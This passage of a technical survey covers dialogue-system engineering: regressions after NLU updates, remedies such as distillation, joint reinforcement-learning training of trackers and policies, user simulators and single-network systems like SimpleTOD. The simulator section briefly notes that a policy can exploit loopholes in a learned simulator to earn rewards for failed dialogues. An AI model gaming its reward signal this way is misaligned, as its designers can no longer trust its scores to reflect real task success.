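The new NLU makes 12 mistakes per 100 turns instead of 20, but more than five times as many go uncorrected. In return, users answer 35 fewer questions. Whether the update helps overall depends on the penalties for questions and wrong values. If every question repairs any mistake and carries a one-point penalty, the 35 points saved are spread over 7.7 more uncorrected mistakes, so the update does harm when the penalty for a wrong value exceeds 35/7.7, or about 4.5 points. The last row uses the rewards from Williams's travel system, where a wrong ticket is 20 points worse than a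 right one.

The final column shows a hypothetical case in which, at a higher threshold, the new NLU passes 70% of turns and is right on 98% of them. The system then accepts fewer wrong values and asks fewer questions than it did originally. The problem was the old threshold, not the new module.

A belief-state system has the same weakness in its update rule, which contains the observation probability P(o|s′,a). If the designer estimated that probability from the old recogniser's errors, the system will give too much or too little weight to the new recogniser's results.

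Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems*, illustrate the problem with a hypothetical finance department that uses a text recogniser to read receipts and a blacklist of fake company names, such as "G00gle llc." with two zeros. Engineers retrain the recogniser on more handwriting and its overall accuracy improves, but it now tends to read zeros as the letter O. The recogniser reads the fake name as "Google llc.", which isn't on the blacklist, so the fraudulent receipt goes through.

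*Zeno* (2023), which includes interviews with 18 people who build machine-learning systems, reports that one team had to switch from Google's speech recognition service to Amazon's because an update had stopped Google's from transcribing filler words such as "um". The team's product needed those words, though most customers would probably consider their removal an improvement.

### When retraining the later modules isn't enough

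The obvious response is to retrain everything downstream of the new module. In principle, if adding noise to the new NLU's output could reproduce the old NLU's output, a perfectly optimised policy can't do worse after retraining, because it could add the noise itself and behave as before. But a more accurate NLU may not meet this condition, because it may have lost information that the policy was using, and real training never optimises the policy perfectly.

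Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, call an update a self-defeating improvement if the new module is better on its own test but at least one later module gets worse, even after retraining. They divide the later module's error into three parts, any of which can grow:

- Upstream error is what remains even with the best possible later module. An NLU might improve on restaurant names, which callers hardly ever use, and get worse at types of food.
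- Downstream approximation error arises when the later module is too simple to use the better input. A policy that can only apply one threshold to every slot can't take advantage of an NLU that is now reliable for areas but not for prices.
- Downstream estimation error arises when the later module has too little training data to learn how to use the new input.

The dialogue examples are ours, as the paper's experiments are about vision. When two modules feed a third and their mistakes tend to cancel out, correcting only one module can make the combination worse. An update can also make the two modules so similar that the second no longer adds any information.

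The experiment used a system like those in self-driving cars. One model estimated distances from a pair of camera images, and separate models used its output to detect cars and pedestrians. The researchers retrained the distance model with a different objective, which reduced its average error from 1.28 to 1.21, and then retrained the detectors. One car detector's average precision in three dimensions fell from 39.9 to 38.8, and another's fell from 33.6 to 32.8. The new distance model was better within 20 metres but worse further away, where most of the cars were.

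Pedestrian detection got worse even though the test included only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the distance estimates had improved. One detector fell from 34.4 to 27.6. The other was unchanged on that measure but got worse when scored from a bird's-eye view. Wu and colleagues suspected that the detectors were also learning from distant pedestrians, whose outlines had become noisier. When they removed those pedestrians from the training data, both detectors did better with the new distance model than with the old one. However, the first detector only returned to 34.2, about its original score. The second rose to 46.1, about three points above the original system.

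Retraining the later module on the new input can fail, and the solution may be to change what that module learns from. It is unclear whether this is common in dialogue systems, since the evidence comes from one vision system, where most of the losses for cars were only about a point.

### Regressions after NLU updates

Several groups at companies that make voice assistants have measured how much an NLU module's behaviour changes between versions. In *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022), Cai, Mansimov and colleagues counted negative flips, the test cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. They replaced the language model inside an NLU module with a larger one and tested both versions on requests about navigation and events. The new version analysed 87.04% of requests completely correctly, up from 85.67%. It fixed about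 4.5% of requests, but another 3.16% were negative flips, which made up almost a quarter of its errors.

Retraining a module can have this effect even when nothing is changed on purpose. Hidey, Liu and Goel (2022), in *Reducing Model Churn*, trained the same NLU module ten times on the same data, varying only the random starting weights and the order of the examples. On four public data sets, all ten versions agreed on between 74% and 80% of the test requests. For "will i need snow tires to drive the sierra nevada mountains this afternoon?", one version predicted a request for the weather and another a request for road conditions. The versions may have similar average accuracy on a test set, but a policy would handle these two requests quite differently.

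*A scalable framework for learning from implicit user feedback* (2020) describes an example from a large commercial assistant. A user trying out one type of media asks for "Wings of Fire", and the updated NLU chooses a different type. The researchers suspect that it had learned to favour whichever type was most common in similar requests. They suggest that the assistant should ask a clarifying question when a request is truly ambiguous.

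These studies measure changes in the NLU's output, not the harm those changes do later in the pipeline. A negative flip may be harmless if the policy asks for confirmation, and harm can occur without any negative flips. In the invented restaurant system, the new NLU could get right all 80 turns that the old version did, plus eight more, and the system would still accept five times as many wrong values because the confidence scores had changed.

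### The remedies and what they cost

The easiest remedy is recalibration, which adjusts a module's confidence scores until, for example, results with a score of 0.9 are right 90% of the time. Wu and colleagues suggest it to make the connection between modules stricter, since a threshold then means the same thing from one version to the next. Each update requires a new sample of labelled data that matches the conditions in which people use the system. The usual methods stretch or compress the scores without changing their order, so they would fix the restaurant system's threshold but not a module that had started to confuse Thai with Turkish.

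A second approach is to train the later modules on realistic mistakes. The cinema-booking policy that Li and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning withstood NLU errors much better than the hand-written one. Xie, Sun and colleagues trained their NLU modules on simulated errors, which they generated by learning how the recogniser's output tended to differ from the true transcript and by swapping slot values that sound alike. Increasing the share of training data with simulated errors from 25% to 50% only raised the F-score from 0.836 to 0.837. This training prepares a module for the kinds of error its designers simulated, but the next version of the upstream module may make other kinds.

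Engineers can also make the new module behave more like the old one, instead of making the later modules more tolerant. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (Xie, Lai and colleagues, 2021) treats this as a constrained optimisation problem, minimising the new model's training loss while keeping its rate of negative flips below a limit C. A flip either happens or doesn't, so the rate has no useful gradient for training. The paper therefore replaces the constraint with a penalty on the difference between the two models' probabilities, which amounts to knowledge distillation, training one model to imitate another. On a set of text classification tasks, this reduced negative flips by about a third.

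Cai and colleagues compared three methods on the NLU update described above:

| Method | Fully correct | Negative flips | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.04% | 3.16% | None |
| Train the new model on the old one's answers | 87.69% | 1.97% | The new model also learns the old one's mistakes |
| Average five new models | 87.65% | 2.70% | Five models to train and run |
| Let the old model choose among the new one's answers | 87.49% | 0.69% | Both versions stay in service |

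In the last method, the new model produces ten candidate analyses, with parts of its network randomly switched off to make them more varied. The old model then scores the candidates, and the system uses the highest-scoring one. Scoring is about five times as fast as producing candidates, so it adds little delay, but the company still has to pay for the memory the old model uses. Switching off less of the network raised accuracy to 88.01% but made the system less compatible with the old model, raising negative flips to 1.26%.

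Imitation was less useful when the only change was more training data. Negative flips fell from 2.98% to 2.61%, and accuracy fell by a third of a point. For routine retraining, Hidey and colleagues recommend training two copies of the module side by side, each learning partly from the other's predictions, and then using only one. On one data set, this raised agreement among ten versions from 75% to 80%. Training takes twice as many parameters, but running the module takes no more computation than before. Averaging three models raised agreement to 86% but took three times the computation to run. *Improving Prediction Backward-Compatiblility in NLP Model Upgrade with Gated Fusion* (2023) introduced a later method that cut negative flips by up to 73.2%, though only on text classification. In *Model Stability with Continuous Data Updates* (2022), Liu, P.V.S and colleagues found that the network's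 architecture and input representation also strongly affect stability.

All these methods were designed to preserve the old model's correct answers, or its answers in general. A policy may also depend on how confident the old module was when it was wrong, and that confidence can change even when the rate of negative flips is low.

Regression tests, which check a new version on cases that the old one handled correctly, can catch some of these problems before release. Srivastava and colleagues recommend reporting two numbers alongside accuracy: the share of the old model's correct answers that the new one keeps, and the share of the new model's errors that the old one also made. For the update by Cai and colleagues, these are about 96% and 76%. *Iterative Stratified Testing and Measurement for Automated Model Updates*, by Dekeyser, Comment and colleagues, tests separate groups of requests and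 uses the results to improve the next version. It reports a 26% relative improvement in accuracy on new kinds of request in a large NLU system. Somebody has to label the test cases and keep them up to date. Teams that use a hosted language model also need to repeat the tests when they have changed nothing themselves, because the provider can replace the model without notice, as *Do It Right!* (2026) warns.

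A regression test of the NLU alone would have revealed the problem in the restaurant system only if it counted wrong values above the threshold. Testing the whole system is more reliable, but *Is Your Goal-Oriented Dialog Model Performing Really Well?* points out that it requires people or simulated users to hold complete conversations. The most informative test would randomly assign live callers to the old or new NLU, first with the old policy and then with a retuned one, and compare task success rates. Neither Cai and colleagues nor Hidey and colleagues ran this test, since both used public data sets, and the tracker experiments used recorded calls. Their results show that updating a module changes what later modules receive, but they don't measure how many more bookings fail as a result.

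The most thorough remedy is to retrain the whole chain in order after every update, since each module must be trained on the final output of the one before it. Engineers can retrain a tracker by running the new NLU over old recordings. A policy is harder to retrain because the recordings don't show how callers would have answered questions the old system never asked. It requires many new conversations or a simulator.

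Retraining may also be impossible to coordinate. Wu and colleagues note that hundreds or thousands of modules can depend on a single one, and that some modules belong to outside providers who won't change them. A team that controls the whole chain could instead train the modules together, using errors in the later ones to correct the earlier ones. That would prevent some self-defeating improvements, but modules that share an input may still need it to change in conflicting ways.

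## Training tracker and policy together by reinforcement learning, 2016 to 2018

In 2016, Zhao and Eskenazi replaced the NLU, tracker and policy with one neural network and trained it by reinforcement learning, so that they could use the result of a whole conversation to correct the steps that led to it. They wanted to remove the mismatch between modules and the difficulty of tracing a failure to the module that caused it, known as the credit assignment problem.

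### The 20-questions game

Their test task was a guessing game. A simulated user thinks of one of 100 famous people, and the system asks yes/no questions about the person's job, birthplace and so on before it guesses. There are 31 possible questions, and each is a slot with three possible values: yes, no and unknown. The user replies in ordinary English, using about 1,200 expressions from recorded telephone conversations. A turn works like this:

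1. The system asks a question, and the user answers.
2. The network combines the answer with its memory of the game so far.
3. It records the answer in a database query as yes, no or unknown.
4. The database returns the number of people who still match, and the network chooses another question or makes a guess.

Asking a question and recording an answer both count as actions. The network estimates Q(b, a), the total reward it can expect after taking action a when its memory of the game is b, and picks the action with the highest estimate. After each action, training moves that estimate towards

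r + γ · maxₐ′ Q(b′, a′)

where r is the immediate reward, b′ is the new memory and γ, here 0.99, is the discount factor. The value of an action therefore depends on what follows it. If recording "yes" after a vague answer tends to lose the game ten questions later, the estimate for that action falls, even though nobody has labelled the answer. A win earns 30 points, a loss −30 and each wrong guess −5. The network also gets a small bonus for narrowing down the list, which speeds up learning without changing which policy is best.

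In a second, hybrid version, the network earns an extra point whenever its entry matches a labelled answer. The researchers also knew exactly how the database would respond to any entry, so after each answer they could work out the consequences of all three possible entries and add them to the training data without asking the user another question.

The baseline's tracker and policy were trained separately, the tracker on labelled answers and the policy as though the tracker never made a mistake. In the table, precision is the share of a system's entries of a given kind that were right, and recall is the share of the user's real answers of that kind that the system recorded correctly.

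| System | Games won | Average turns | "Yes" precision / recall | "No" precision / recall | "Unknown" precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate tracker and policy | 68.5% | 12.2 | 0.96 / 0.97 | 0.94 / 0.95 | 0.99 / 0.60 |
| Joint, rewards only | 85.6% | 21.6 | 1.00 / 0.93 | 0.95 / 0.51 | 0.21 / 0.77 |
| Joint, rewards and labels (hybrid) | 90.5% | 19.2 | 0.98 / 0.92 | 0.94 / 0.93 | 0.54 / 0.60 |

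The baseline's tracker classified answers best, yet the baseline lost the most games. Zhao and Eskenazi's explanation is that some mistakes do more harm than others, while an ordinary classifier treats all wrong labels as equally bad. If a user wants to send an email, deleting it does much more damage than opening it for editing. In the game, confusing "yes" with "no" can remove the right person from the list, while wrongly labelling an answer "unknown" only wastes a question.

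Suppose a wrong "yes" always turns a win into a loss, a difference of 60 points, and "unknown" delays the win by one question. A question takes two steps (asking and recording), so the delay reduces a 30-point win by about 2%, or 0.6 points. The tracker should then record "yes" only if the chance of a mistake is below 0.6/60, or 1%. The network trained on rewards alone was similarly cautious. Almost all its "yes" entries were right, but it missed about half of the real "no" answers, and about four fifths of its "unknown" entries were wrong.

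This explanation fits the hybrid less well. Its "no" entries were right exactly as often as the baseline's and its "yes" entries only slightly more often, but its win rate was 22 points higher. The rest of the advantage probably came from the policy. The baseline's policy was trained without wrong entries, so it had no incentive to double-check and guessed after relatively few questions. Zhao and Eskenazi did not test the obvious alternative of keeping the separate tracker and training the policy on its real output, including its mistakes.

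The network also learned what to remember, so it needed no hand-written list of dialogue states. The 31 slots can hold 3³¹ different records, more than 600 trillion, and a designer would normally have to choose which of their features the policy receives. After 20,000 training steps, a simple linear model fitted to the network's memory explained only 5% of the variation in how many guesses the network had made. After 100,000 steps, it explained 77%. All the slots had the same three values, which helped because one small network could fill in any of them. A slot with 91 types of food would require much more trial and error.

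### Cinema tickets and injected errors

Li, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *End-to-End Task-Completion Neural Dialogue Systems*, thought the game was too simple to show much, because its answers were hard to misunderstand and its users could not ask questions. They built the cinema-booking system described earlier, which has 29 slots and lets users ask about films, theatres and times. In that system, the learned policy succeeded far more often than the hand-written one, and its success rate fell by a smaller proportion when NLU errors were injected.

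Despite the "end-to-end" in the title, this comparison doesn't measure joint training, because the experiment had no NLU module to train. The simulated user sent its dialogue acts directly to the system, and a separate program corrupted some of them. The researchers trained a policy to cope with this corrupted input. They also trained the policy on full sentences with a real NLU module, where it took longer to learn but still beat the rule-based agent. They write that reinforcement learning can fine-tune every neural component, but they do not compare a fine-tuned NLU with a fixed one.

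Their breakdown of the errors is still useful for designing an NLU module. Intent errors mislabel what the user is doing, either within a group, such as taking a request for the theatre as a request for the film's title, or across groups, such as taking a request for the title as a statement of it. Both kinds did about the same harm, and raising the intent error rate from 0% to 20% made the learned policy only slightly worse. Slot errors did more harm. Wrong values were the most harmful, while deleting a slot and replacing it with a different one were about equally harmful.

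In their companion study of NLU errors, Li and colleagues suggest that a policy can often recover from a mislabelled intent because it can partly infer what the user meant from the slots and can ask for confirmation. They had not yet tested this explanation.

The hand-written policy was a weak baseline, because a policy like this often fails even when the NLU is perfect. In one sample conversation, the user asks for tickets to *Zoolander 2* and the system then asks which film the user wants. In another, the user asks when a film starts and which theatre is showing it. The system goes through its own list of questions and books three tickets without answering either of the user's, which counts as a failure.

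Better hand-written rules are much harder for learned policies to beat. *A Benchmarking Environment for Reinforcement Learning Based Task Oriented Dialogue Management* (Casanueva, Budzianowski and colleagues, 2017) compared four learning methods with a carefully designed hand-written policy on 18 simulated tasks, using the same rule-based tracker throughout. After 4,000 training dialogues, the best learning method averaged 80.7% success, compared with 92.1% for the hand-written policy. At an error rate of 30%, the best learned policy matched the rules on the smallest domain, which had three search slots, but was about 12 points behind on the two larger domains, which had six and eleven. The learning methods therefore still did worse as the dialogue state grew. More training might have narrowed the gap, but given these results, it is hard to attribute the whole difference in the cinema experiment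 to learning.

### Learning from a teacher's corrections

Another problem with learning from recorded dialogues is that they mostly show competent agents, so they contain few examples of how to recover from a mistake. Once the network makes a mistake in live use, it is in a situation that was rare or absent in its training data, and is likely to make another.

Errors add up quickly when a system can't recover from them. Suppose a system makes mistakes on 5% of familiar turns. If it always recovers immediately, an eight-turn dialogue has an average of 0.4 bad turns. If it never recovers, turn t is bad with probability 1 − 0.95ᵗ, and summing over eight turns gives an average of 1.6 bad turns, four times as many.

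Liu, Tür and colleagues (2018), in *Dialogue Learning with Human Teaching and Feedback*, tackled this in three stages. They first trained a cinema-booking network on 100,000 recorded dialogues. Then they let it converse while a teacher corrected its record of the user's goal after each turn, and they retrained it with the corrected dialogues added to the training data. Because the network's own actions shaped these dialogues, the corrections covered mistakes it actually made. Correcting every turn takes a lot of work, so the last stage used reinforcement learning with feedback only at the end of each dialogue, which gave 15 points for a success and took off one point for every turn.

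The parts that read the sentence, track the goal and choose the action were all trained together. They passed each other lists of numbers instead of fixed labels, so a correction to the action could also change how the network read words. Only the database query and the reply templates were left out of the training.

On recorded dialogues, the network's joint goal accuracy was 84.57%. In live conversations with a user simulator it fell to 50.51%, and 500 dialogues with a teacher raised it to 67.47%. But the simulator also used new phrasings in the live test, so the drop combines the effects of unfamiliar situations and unfamiliar wording, and we cannot tell from this experiment how much each contributed.

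Reinforcement learning after the teaching stage raised both task success and tracking accuracy. Without teaching, the network's successful dialogues were the shortest, because it completed the easy tasks, which take few turns, and failed the harder ones.

The "human teaching" in the title was also mostly left for future work. In the experiments, the simulator played the user during both teaching and reinforcement learning. People took part only at the end, when paid judges read 100 simulated conversations per system and rated each reply from 1 to 5. The average rating was 3.99 after training on recorded dialogues, 4.38 after 1,000 dialogues with a teacher and 4.60 after reinforcement learning.

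### How much of the gain comes from joint training

The gain in the 20-questions game has two parts. Let J(π, T) be the average result of policy π with tracker T. The baseline combined a separately trained tracker, T_sep, with a policy trained on perfect records, π_clean. If π_noisy is a policy trained on the separate tracker's real output, then

J(π_joint, T_joint) − J(π_clean, T_sep) = [J(π_noisy, T_sep) − J(π_clean, T_sep)] + [J(π_joint, T_joint) − J(π_noisy, T_sep)]

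Zhao and Eskenazi measured only the total gain, which combines the gain from exposing the policy to realistic mistakes during training with the gain that requires joint training. A team can get the first while keeping its old tracker.

Evidence for the first part goes back to the belief-state systems. In *Training and Evaluation of the HIS POMDP Dialogue System in Noise*, Gašić, Keizer and colleagues (2008) trained a policy for the Hidden Information State system without changing the belief tracker. They used a simulated user and raised the error rate in stages. In 432 spoken dialogues with 36 people, divided equally among four systems, the trained policy fully completed 78.7% of tasks, compared with 63.9% for a hand-written policy on the same tracker. This gain of almost 15 points came without joint training, although it combines the effects of learning and noise.

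Their simulations come closer to isolating the effect of the noise. When the input was only the recogniser's top guess, training the policy with errors made little difference. When the input included the top two guesses, the policy trained with errors succeeded more often at high error rates than the one trained without them. Training with errors seems to help most when the input also contains a clue to what the user actually said.

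Lemon and Liu (2007), in *Dialogue Policy Learning for combinations of Noise and User Simulation*, found that even in low noise, policies trained in high noise did slightly better than those trained in low noise. With a cooperative simulated user, the average reward was 74.7 against 73.7. Casanueva and colleagues found a much larger effect when policies trained on clean input were tested with errors. Performance fell sharply, especially in the larger domains. In *Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Systems with Large Action Spaces* (2018), the performance of policies trained at a 15% error rate declined steadily as the rate rose from 0% to 50%, with no peak at 15%, so the policies had not specialised in their training conditions.

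Liu, Tür and colleagues (2017) most directly tested whether it helps to train the tracker along with the policy, in *End-to-End Optimization of Task-Oriented Dialogue Model with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a forerunner of the teaching study. They took one network trained on recorded dialogues and used reinforcement learning to adjust either the policy alone or the whole network. Judges rated the original at 3.99, the policy-only version at 4.26 and the fully trained version at 4.39, so about two thirds of the improvement came without changing the tracker. The remaining third is less certain, because the reported spread around each average is about 0.09. In simulation, the fully trained version also succeeded more often and took fewer turns.

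Chen, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for On-line Dialogue State Tracking*, later trained a tracker and policy alternately, keeping one fixed while the other learned. The reward was 1 for a successful dialogue, minus 0.05 per turn. They also penalised the new tracker for differing too much from an existing one, and training collapsed when they removed this penalty. In the comparison system, only the policy was trained, on the same noisy input and for the same number of dialogues. The table gives success rates and average turns in simulation.

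| Task | Stage | Only the policy learns | Tracker learns, then policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants | After the tracker's training | 76.9%, 5.0 turns | 77.5%, 4.5 turns |
| Restaurants | After the policy's retraining | 78.4%, 5.0 turns | 81.0%, 4.6 turns |
| Tourist information | After the tracker's training | 74.4%, 6.6 turns | 71.3%, 4.1 turns |
| Tourist information | After the policy's retraining | 75.4%, 6.6 turns | 79.5%, 4.3 turns |

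On the tourist task, changing the tracker alone made dialogues much shorter but lowered the success rate by three points. The reward favored this trade-off, because saving an average of 2.4 turns per dialogue counted as much as 12 more successes per hundred dialogues. Once the policy had adapted to the new tracker, the success rate rose by eight points.

The final advantage of joint training over training only the policy was 2.6 points on one task and 4.1 on the other, along with shorter dialogues. Even that may overstate the benefit of joint training, since the new tracker was a neural network and the old one a simple polynomial with few parameters. The tasks are too different to subtract these figures from the 17 to 22 points in the guessing game, but they suggest that much of that gap arose because the baseline policy did not account for tracking errors, a flaw its designers could have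 fixed without joint training.

Joint training also makes it harder to replace a module later, because changing only the tracker or only the policy can bring back the mismatch between them. Chen and colleagues kept the modules separate partly for this reason and partly so that teams could still use a readable, hand-written policy. Zhao and Eskenazi wrote that their single network still needed to be easier to debug and correct.

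### Simulated users and the number of dialogues

All these systems learned from simulated users, and it is difficult to tell whether a simulator is good enough. *A User Simulator for Task-Completion Dialogues* (Li, Lipton and colleagues, 2016) describes the simulator used in the cinema experiments. It picks a goal, such as booking two tickets for a certain film tomorrow, from a collection based on 280 labelled dialogues. It keeps a stack of things it still has to say or ask, and chooses its next action by hand-written rules. Li, Lipton and colleagues note that the field had no agreed measure of a simulator's quality. They preferred rules to a simulator learned from data because a policy can find loopholes in a learned simulator and collect rewards for dialogues that did not succeed.

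Liu and Lane (2017), in *Iterative Policy Learning in End-to-End Trainable Task-Oriented Neural Dialog Models*, argued that building a reliable user simulator is often as hard as building the dialogue system. They considered the simulator in the 20-questions study too basic, since its short, simple replies would not prepare a system for real speech. They instead trained a simulator on recorded dialogues, then improved it and the system in alternation, 100 dialogues at a time. Trained this way, the two could adapt to each other in ways that don't work with anyone else. To limit this, Liu and Lane kept some randomness in the simulated user's choices during testing.

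The choice of simulated user can matter more than the error rate. Lemon and Liu tested policies in low noise on an uncooperative user, who was as likely to say nothing as to answer. The policy trained on that user averaged 37.6 points, compared with 23.7 for the one trained on a cooperative user. Their uncooperative user was deliberately extreme, but real callers also vary in ways a designer may not anticipate. Li, Wang and colleagues (2018) accepted in *Microsoft Dialogue Challenge* that simulated users would inevitably differ somewhat from real ones. They planned to evaluate the entries in their competition both in simulation and in conversations with human judges.

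Tests with people are encouraging but narrow. Li and colleagues compared their cinema policies in 110 conversations with eight people from their own organisation, and the learned one did significantly better. *Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Systems with Large Action Spaces* trained three policies only on a simulator, then tested them in roughly 900 telephone dialogues, of which the callers judged about 89% successful. One policy chose directly among 1,035 possible actions instead of 15 summary actions, so a large action space need not prevent learning. But the callers were given restaurant tasks, and none tried a hand-written policy for comparison. The researchers trained only the policy, so the result is not evidence for or against joint training.

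Training with people instead of a simulator would take a great many conversations. Liu and colleagues found in their teaching study that a network with no earlier training still rarely succeeded after 10,000 simulated dialogues, because it had to learn to understand language and plan a conversation at the same time. Chen and colleagues used 80,000 for the tourist task. The trial of 432 dialogues by Gašić and colleagues took about 30 person-days, including transcription and analysis. At that rate, 80,000 dialogues would take more than 5,500 person-days, or over 20 years for one person. Automatic training would need less transcription, but people would still have to talk to the system while it learned, and it would perform poorly for most of that time.

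## One network for the whole dialogue, 2016 to 2022

While some researchers trained dialogue networks by trial and error, others used supervised learning, training a network on recorded conversations to reproduce the system's side of each turn. This requires no user simulator, and a few hundred dialogues can be enough for a small task. But people have to label whatever the network can't learn from the words alone, and the early systems differed mainly in what had to be labeled.

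### Three early networks and the labels they needed

Wen, Vandyke and colleagues (2016), in *A Network-based End-to-End Trainable Task-oriented Dialogue System*, built a system that searched 99 restaurants in Cambridge. One part of the network turned the user's sentence into a list of numbers that replaced a hand-defined dialogue act. A separate tracker for each slot kept a probability for every value, and an ordinary program queried the database with the most probable values. A policy network combined the sentence, the trackers' probabilities and the number of matches into a second list of numbers. A generator used that list to write a reply with placeholders, which the program filled in from the restaurant's record.

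Wen and colleagues use "end-to-end trainable" to mean that every module except the database query learns from data. They first trained the trackers on labelled slot values, then froze them and trained the rest to predict the words of the recorded replies, so they could not use errors in the system's replies to correct the trackers. The system needed state labels but no dialogue-act labels. Paid online workers playing the system's part supplied the state labels by entering the user's requests in a form, which they had to do before they could search. Collecting about 680 dialogues took three days and cost roughly $400.

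The state labels were essential. In one version, the researchers removed the trackers that recorded which details the user had asked for, such as a phone number. The network still found a suitable restaurant in 90% of test dialogues, but it both found one and answered every question in only 31%, compared with 75% for the equivalent full model. The full system also could not ask for confirmation when it was uncertain, a weakness that belief-state systems had been designed to avoid.

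Bordes, Boureau and Weston (2016) eliminated slots in *Learning End-to-End Goal-Oriented Dialog*. Their memory network stores each past utterance as a list of numbers, finds those most relevant to the user's latest sentence, and ranks thousands of candidates, which include both replies and database queries. The network needs no state labels, but its training transcripts must include the queries. For real calls from the second Dialog State Tracking Challenge, the researchers had to reconstruct the queries from the challenge's state labels, so preparing the training data still depended on state labelling.

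On simulated restaurant bookings, the network chose the right reply 96.1% of the time but got every reply right in only 49.4% of dialogues. The dialogues averaged 18 system turns, and 0.961¹⁸ is about 0.49, so independent mistakes would produce roughly this result. The test supplied the correct history at every turn, so errors could not propagate. When the dialogues mentioned cuisines and places absent from the training dialogues, accuracy fell to 65.5% and the network made at least one mistake in every dialogue. It also struggled to offer restaurants in order of their ratings, which a programmer could implement in a line or two of code.

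In *A Copy-Augmented Sequence-to-Sequence Architecture Gives Good Performance on Task-Oriented Dialogue*, Eric and Manning (2017) also left out the explicit state, but let their network copy words directly from the conversation. It scored about seven points higher than memory networks on individual replies. Le, Sahoo and colleagues (2020) point out in *UniConv* that putting database records into the network's memory becomes impractical with thousands of entries, because the memory required grows with the database.

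Williams, Asadi and Zweig (2017), in *Hybrid Code Networks*, left jobs such as sorting to ordinary code. The developer writes code that recognises and stores names and values, along with a list of reply templates and database calls. The network learns only which of these actions to take next. The code can also supply a mask m(a), which is 1 for a permitted action and 0 for a forbidden one. The final probabilities are

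P′(a) = m(a) · P(a) / Σₐ′ m(a′) · P(a′)

If a bank customer has not logged in, the mask sets the probability of reading out the balance to exactly zero. Williams had built the same kind of guarantee into his AT&T dialler in 2008.

With about 250 lines of code, the hybrid network got every simulated dialogue completely right, including those with unfamiliar names. On the real calls, it needed only 200 training dialogues to match earlier networks trained on 1,618, but no version got more than 1.9% of whole dialogues right. The test calls used a different policy from the training calls, and the score counted only exact matches, so a sensible reply could be marked wrong.

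A hybrid network needs examples of correct actions but no state labels. Williams and colleagues checked each system action in logs from two of Microsoft's customer-support services. They corrected the first wrong action in a dialogue and discarded the rest, since nobody knew how the customer would have replied to the correction. The network outperformed Microsoft's hand-written rules after about 30 dialogues, without a state tracker or task-specific code. That is impressive for so little data, although these dialogues averaged only about two system turns.

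### Writing the whole turn as text

Sequicity, which Lei and colleagues introduced in 2018, kept the dialogue state but wrote it as text. As *Effective Data Augmentation Approaches to End-to-End Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2019) describes it, the network first writes a short "belief span", such as "cheap, Thai, centre", which a program uses to query the database. The same network then writes the reply from the span and the search result. This greatly reduces the problem of state growth, because the network writes a few words for each slot instead of listing the combinations. Training still requires the correct state for every turn.

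According to *Domain Adaptive Dialog Generation via Meta Learning* (2019), Sequicity also copies words from the user's sentence when it writes the span, and from the span when it writes the reply. A wrong word in the span can therefore end up in the reply.

Hosseini-Asl, McCann and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Language Model for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, extended the idea to the system's action. Their system, SimpleTOD, started from GPT-2, a language model already trained to predict the next word of web text, or from a smaller version of it. Let h be the conversation so far, b the state, d the database result, a the action and r the reply. The probability of everything the network writes in a turn is

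P(b | h) · P(a | h, b, d) · P(r | h, b, d, a)

There is no factor for d because a program computes d from b. Each of the three factors is a product of probabilities, one for each word or part of a word. Training raises the probability of the recorded sequence, so the network learns to track, decide and reply by the same method.

We can follow the restaurant example through one turn:

1. The network receives the conversation, which ends with "Thai food, somewhere downtown". Markers show who said what.
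2. It writes the state: `restaurant price cheap, restaurant food thai, restaurant area centre`.
3. The program pauses the network, queries the database and adds the result, `1 match`, to the text.
4. The network writes the action: `restaurant inform name, restaurant inform price, restaurant inform food`.
5. It writes the reply with placeholders: `NAME serves PRICE FOOD food`. The program turns this into "The House serves cheap Thai food".

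Suppose the network gives the correct state a probability of 0.9, the correct action 0.8 and the recorded reply 0.5. The whole sequence then has a probability of 0.36, and the training loss is −ln 0.36, or about 1.02.

SimpleTOD needs labels for both states and actions. In *SOLOIST*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2020) dropped the action, leaving P(b | h) · P(r | h, b, d), which requires only state labels. They first trained the network on about 36,000 labelled dialogues from other tasks. After further training on only 50 restaurant dialogues, it succeeded in 55.5% of test dialogues, compared with 44.5% without the earlier training.

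### What a single network changes

SimpleTOD's later steps still have access to the user's words, unlike a policy that receives only the dialogue state. If a user asks for somewhere quiet and there is no slot for noise, the reply can still take the request into account.

SimpleTOD also generates the state from scratch at each turn using the conversation, unlike trackers that reuse their last state. If it writes `food turkish` by mistake, the mistake doesn't automatically carry over to the next turn, and Hosseini-Asl and colleagues report cases where the network corrected an earlier error. However, the system's replies stay in the conversation, so an offer of Turkish food can still cause errors later.

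All the steps also share the same weights, so what the network learns about Thai restaurants while tracking can help it write replies, though it is not clear that this matters much. When Hosseini-Asl and colleagues trained three separate copies of the model for states, actions and replies, the overall score was almost the same. Starting from a pretrained language model made far more difference, with joint goal accuracy of 54.5%, compared with 16.5% without pretraining. A pipeline of three pretrained models that all read the full conversation might therefore have most of the advantages of a single network.

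### Errors inside the network

If the network writes `food turkish`, the program still runs the wrong query and retrieves a Turkish restaurant. Rereading the conversation then helps little, because the reply `NAME serves PRICE FOOD food` is the same whichever restaurant the program retrieves, and the program will fill it in from the wrong record. The network could keep the mistake from reaching the user only by writing a different reply, such as a question about the food.

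Ordinary training gives it no reason to learn this. If we mark the correct labels with asterisks, the loss is

L = −log P(b\* | h) − log P(a\* | h, b\*, d\*) − log P(r\* | h, b\*, d\*, a\*)

The second and third terms always contain the correct state b\*. In the example, the network writes a wrong state 10% of the time, but the loss is 1.02 whether it would then double-check the food or book a Turkish table. In use, the later steps receive the state the network wrote. This is module mismatch inside a single network. The 20-questions baseline had a similar flaw, since its policy was trained on perfect records.

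We can estimate the damage by comparing each network's results when it is given correct states with its results when it relies on states it generated itself. The table gives success rates on MultiWOZ 2.0, where success means the system offered something suitable and gave every detail the user asked for. DAMD, from *Task-Oriented Dialog Systems that Consider Multiple Appropriate Responses under the Same Context* (2019), writes belief spans as Sequicity does but has no pretrained language model. BORT is a later system designed to resist wrong states. All four networks are tiny by 2026 standards, so the differences between the columns are more informative than the scores.

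| System | Correct states | Generated states | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAMD | 77.9% | 60.4% | 17.5 points |
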